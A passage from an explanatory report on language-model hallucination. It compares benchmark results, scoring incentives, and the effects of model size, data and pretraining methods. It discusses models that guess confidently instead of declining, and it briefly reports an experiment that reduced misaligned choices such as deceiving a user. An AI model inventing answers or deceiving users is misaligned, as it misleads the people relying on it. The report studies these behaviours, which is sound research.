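c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54,

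which gives c ≈ 59%. It answered about 5% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 37%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% correct, and had an index of 46, so about 22% of its answers must have been wrong. Its rate was therefore roughly 70%. Claude Fable 5.1 knew more of the answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon was much more willing to decline when it didn't know.

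Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower rate, 4%, but it answered fewer questions correctly. Its index was outside the top three and so no higher than 46, which by the same calculation puts its accuracy at about 48% at most. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore clearer evidence that a model can answer more than half of a difficult set of factual questions correctly and seldom invent answers to the rest.

There is no sign that developers commonly lowered their models' rates by training on the tenth of the questions that Artificial Analysis publishes. For the 86 models tested when version 1.1 appeared, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

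Scoring may also have encouraged caution, as Kalai and colleagues argue it should. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the current version of Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 1,500 of the 3,000 questions right and declines the rest, which earns 5 points for accuracy and 5 for its hallucination rate. If it attempts 100 more questions and gets 60 right, its total rises from 10.00 to 10.06. If it gets only 40 right, its total falls to 9.93. In this example, guessing helps only when an answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. Hallucination rates began to fall before this version of the index existed, so it can't have caused the whole decline.

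### Tests that disagree about size

*HalluHard* (2026) found that larger models in the GPT-5 and Claude families hallucinated less than smaller ones. It uses multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and checks whether the sources a model cites support what it wrote. On AA-Omniscience, however, the largest models in both families had the highest hallucination rates.

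Different denominators can explain much of this conflict. The table uses the March results with reasoning on, set to high for GPT-5. "Wrong among answers given" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of correct and incorrect answers, leaving out partial answers.

| Model | Correct | Rate | Wrong among all questions | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 18% | 56% | 46% | 72% |
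| GPT-5 mini | 24% | 54% | 41% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 82% | 49% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 17% | 26% | 22% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 60% | 32% | 42% |

Claude Opus 4.5 looks more than twice as bad as Haiku by the rate, but it has the smallest share of wrong answers among those given of the three models, and GPT-5 likewise has the smallest share in its family. A test that checks the claims in long responses is closer to the last column, because a model asked for a detailed response will nearly always make some claims, and the score depends on how many are false. More knowledge can improve that score even if a model never learns to decline.

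*PhantomBench* (2026) points in the opposite direction. Its largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models did worse than smaller ones.

This result can come from the kind of question asked. A larger model is more likely to have learned the answer to a question that has one, but a question about something that does not exist has no correct answer to learn. In that case c is 0 and w equals h, so the score depends entirely on how often the model declines.

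More knowledge could make it harder for a model to decline questions about things that don't exist. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name was enough to suppress the features that lead the model to decline. A larger model recognizes more names, and an invented drug or court case may resemble several real ones it has learned about, which would give it more material for a plausible answer. The circuit study did not compare models of different sizes, so this mechanism is only a possibility.

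Model size can matter less when a question contains visible clues that the model should decline. On AbstentionBench, where many questions contain a false premise or lack a necessary fact, the three sizes of Llama 3.1 declined almost equally often. On AA-Omniscience, the rates for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the same series differed by 33 points. A model of any size can learn to decline when a question lacks a necessary number, but an obscure factual question contains no similar clue.

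### GPT-4.5 and InstructGPT

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it described the model mainly as an advance in pretraining, with more computation and data. It also published SimpleQA results for GPT-4.5 and three other models. The share of questions each model declined is what remains after subtracting its shares of correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong-answer share |
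|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 80.3% | 4.7% | 94% |
| o1 | 47.0% | 44.0% | 9.0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% | 99% |

OpenAI called the second column a hallucination rate, and GPT-4.5 had the lowest of the four models. Its rate was 24.7 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's, entirely because it answered more questions correctly. When it did not have the answer, it guessed instead of declining about 99% of the time.

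When Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on the same questions, it made fewer errors by declining most of them, with 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. The better choice depends on the penalty L for a wrong answer. The two models score equally when

62.5 − 37.1L = 16.0 − 20.8L,

or L ≈ 2.9. A user would prefer GPT-4.5 at any lower penalty and GPT-5-mini at any higher one. The two tests took place at different times and may have differed in their settings, so the exact figure is uncertain.

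An older comparison favoured post-training over size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that labelers preferred the version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's output about 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task.

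Tasks such as summarizing a text, where the response should contain only information from the input, provided a more relevant measure than the labelers' preferences. On these tasks, InstructGPT added made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This shows that a small amount of post-training can reduce invention when the correct information is in the input. It does not show what happens when the information is missing, because a model can summarize a text accurately without having to notice that it lacks a fact.

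GPT-3 was also a base model, so part of its disadvantage was that its output often didn't follow instructions. In a similar comparison between two current models, the gap would be smaller, because every leading model now has extensive post-training.

### Separating size, data and computation

More parameters, more text and more computation usually arrive together. For an ordinary transformer, the computation needed for training is roughly

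C ≈ 6ND

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can't double the model or the data without also doubling C.

The Llama 3.1 series comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because Meta trained all three models on about 15 trillion tokens. The two Hermes 4 models built on Llama 3.1 therefore differ in parameters and computation, but hardly in the amount of pretraining data. For Gemma 3, Google increased the data along with the size, using 2 trillion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model, 4 trillion for the 4-billion one and 14 trillion for the 27-billion one, so we can't attribute the changes in the Gemma models' rates to either size or data.

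A model with more parameters doesn't always do more computation per token. Some of the larger Qwen3.5 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. The version with 397 billion parameters uses 17 billion at a time, so it does less computation per token than the 27-billion version, which uses all of its weights. The larger model's higher accuracy fits the idea that factual recall depends on how much a model can store, although the two models may also have been trained differently.

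Companies with closed models don't disclose how much data, how many parameters or how much post-training they used. Grok 4 was the most accurate model when AA-Omniscience launched, and Artificial Analysis suggested that its size might be the reason, but had to rely on a remark by Elon Musk that it had 3 trillion parameters. Anthropic sells Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as small, medium and large models without publishing their sizes. Differences between their results could come from data or post-training as easily as from scale.

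None of the leaderboard comparisons changes only the data. More recent data is unlikely to explain much of the original results, since fewer than 2% of the questions became answerable only in 2025. Miao and Kearns varied only the data in their experiments with repeated facts, and errors rose with the share of facts seen only once. More text therefore helps if it repeats rare facts, but it also adds new facts that appear just once.

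### Putting the wanted behaviour into pretraining

A developer can also use data to affect a model's behaviour directly, by including examples or labels in the pretraining text instead of teaching the model how to respond after pretraining.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained small models, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to avoid offensive text, personal information or badly formatted code. In the most successful method, an automatic scorer rated each piece of training text, and the researchers put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learned from all the text, including the bad parts, but learned to predict it differently after each marker:

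p(text | good) and p(text | bad).

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" reports that pretraining a model on text marked "good" or "bad", then prompting it with the "good" marker, reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten. This worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same kind of feedback, which suggests that a habit is easier to avoid during pretraining than to remove later.

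In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues applied similar ideas to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They filtered harmful text, rewrote some of it to make it safer and added examples of refusals. Attempts to make the model produce harmful content succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, with no loss of performance on general tasks.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effects of pretraining data survive post-training. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents in which AI systems behaved well reduced the rate of misaligned choices, such as deceiving a user, from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the differences between the models but did not remove them.

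These experiments change the data while keeping the model size fixed, so they show that pretraining can shape behaviour as well as knowledge. But all three dealt with conduct or content, which a scorer can judge from the text alone. A scorer cannot tell from a sentence about someone's birthday whether a model will know that date at the end of pretraining. Admissions of ignorance in ordinary text have the same problem, because they reflect what the writer knew rather than what the model will know. A developer could train a model once, find the facts it failed to learn and label those for a second run, but the second model might learn different facts.
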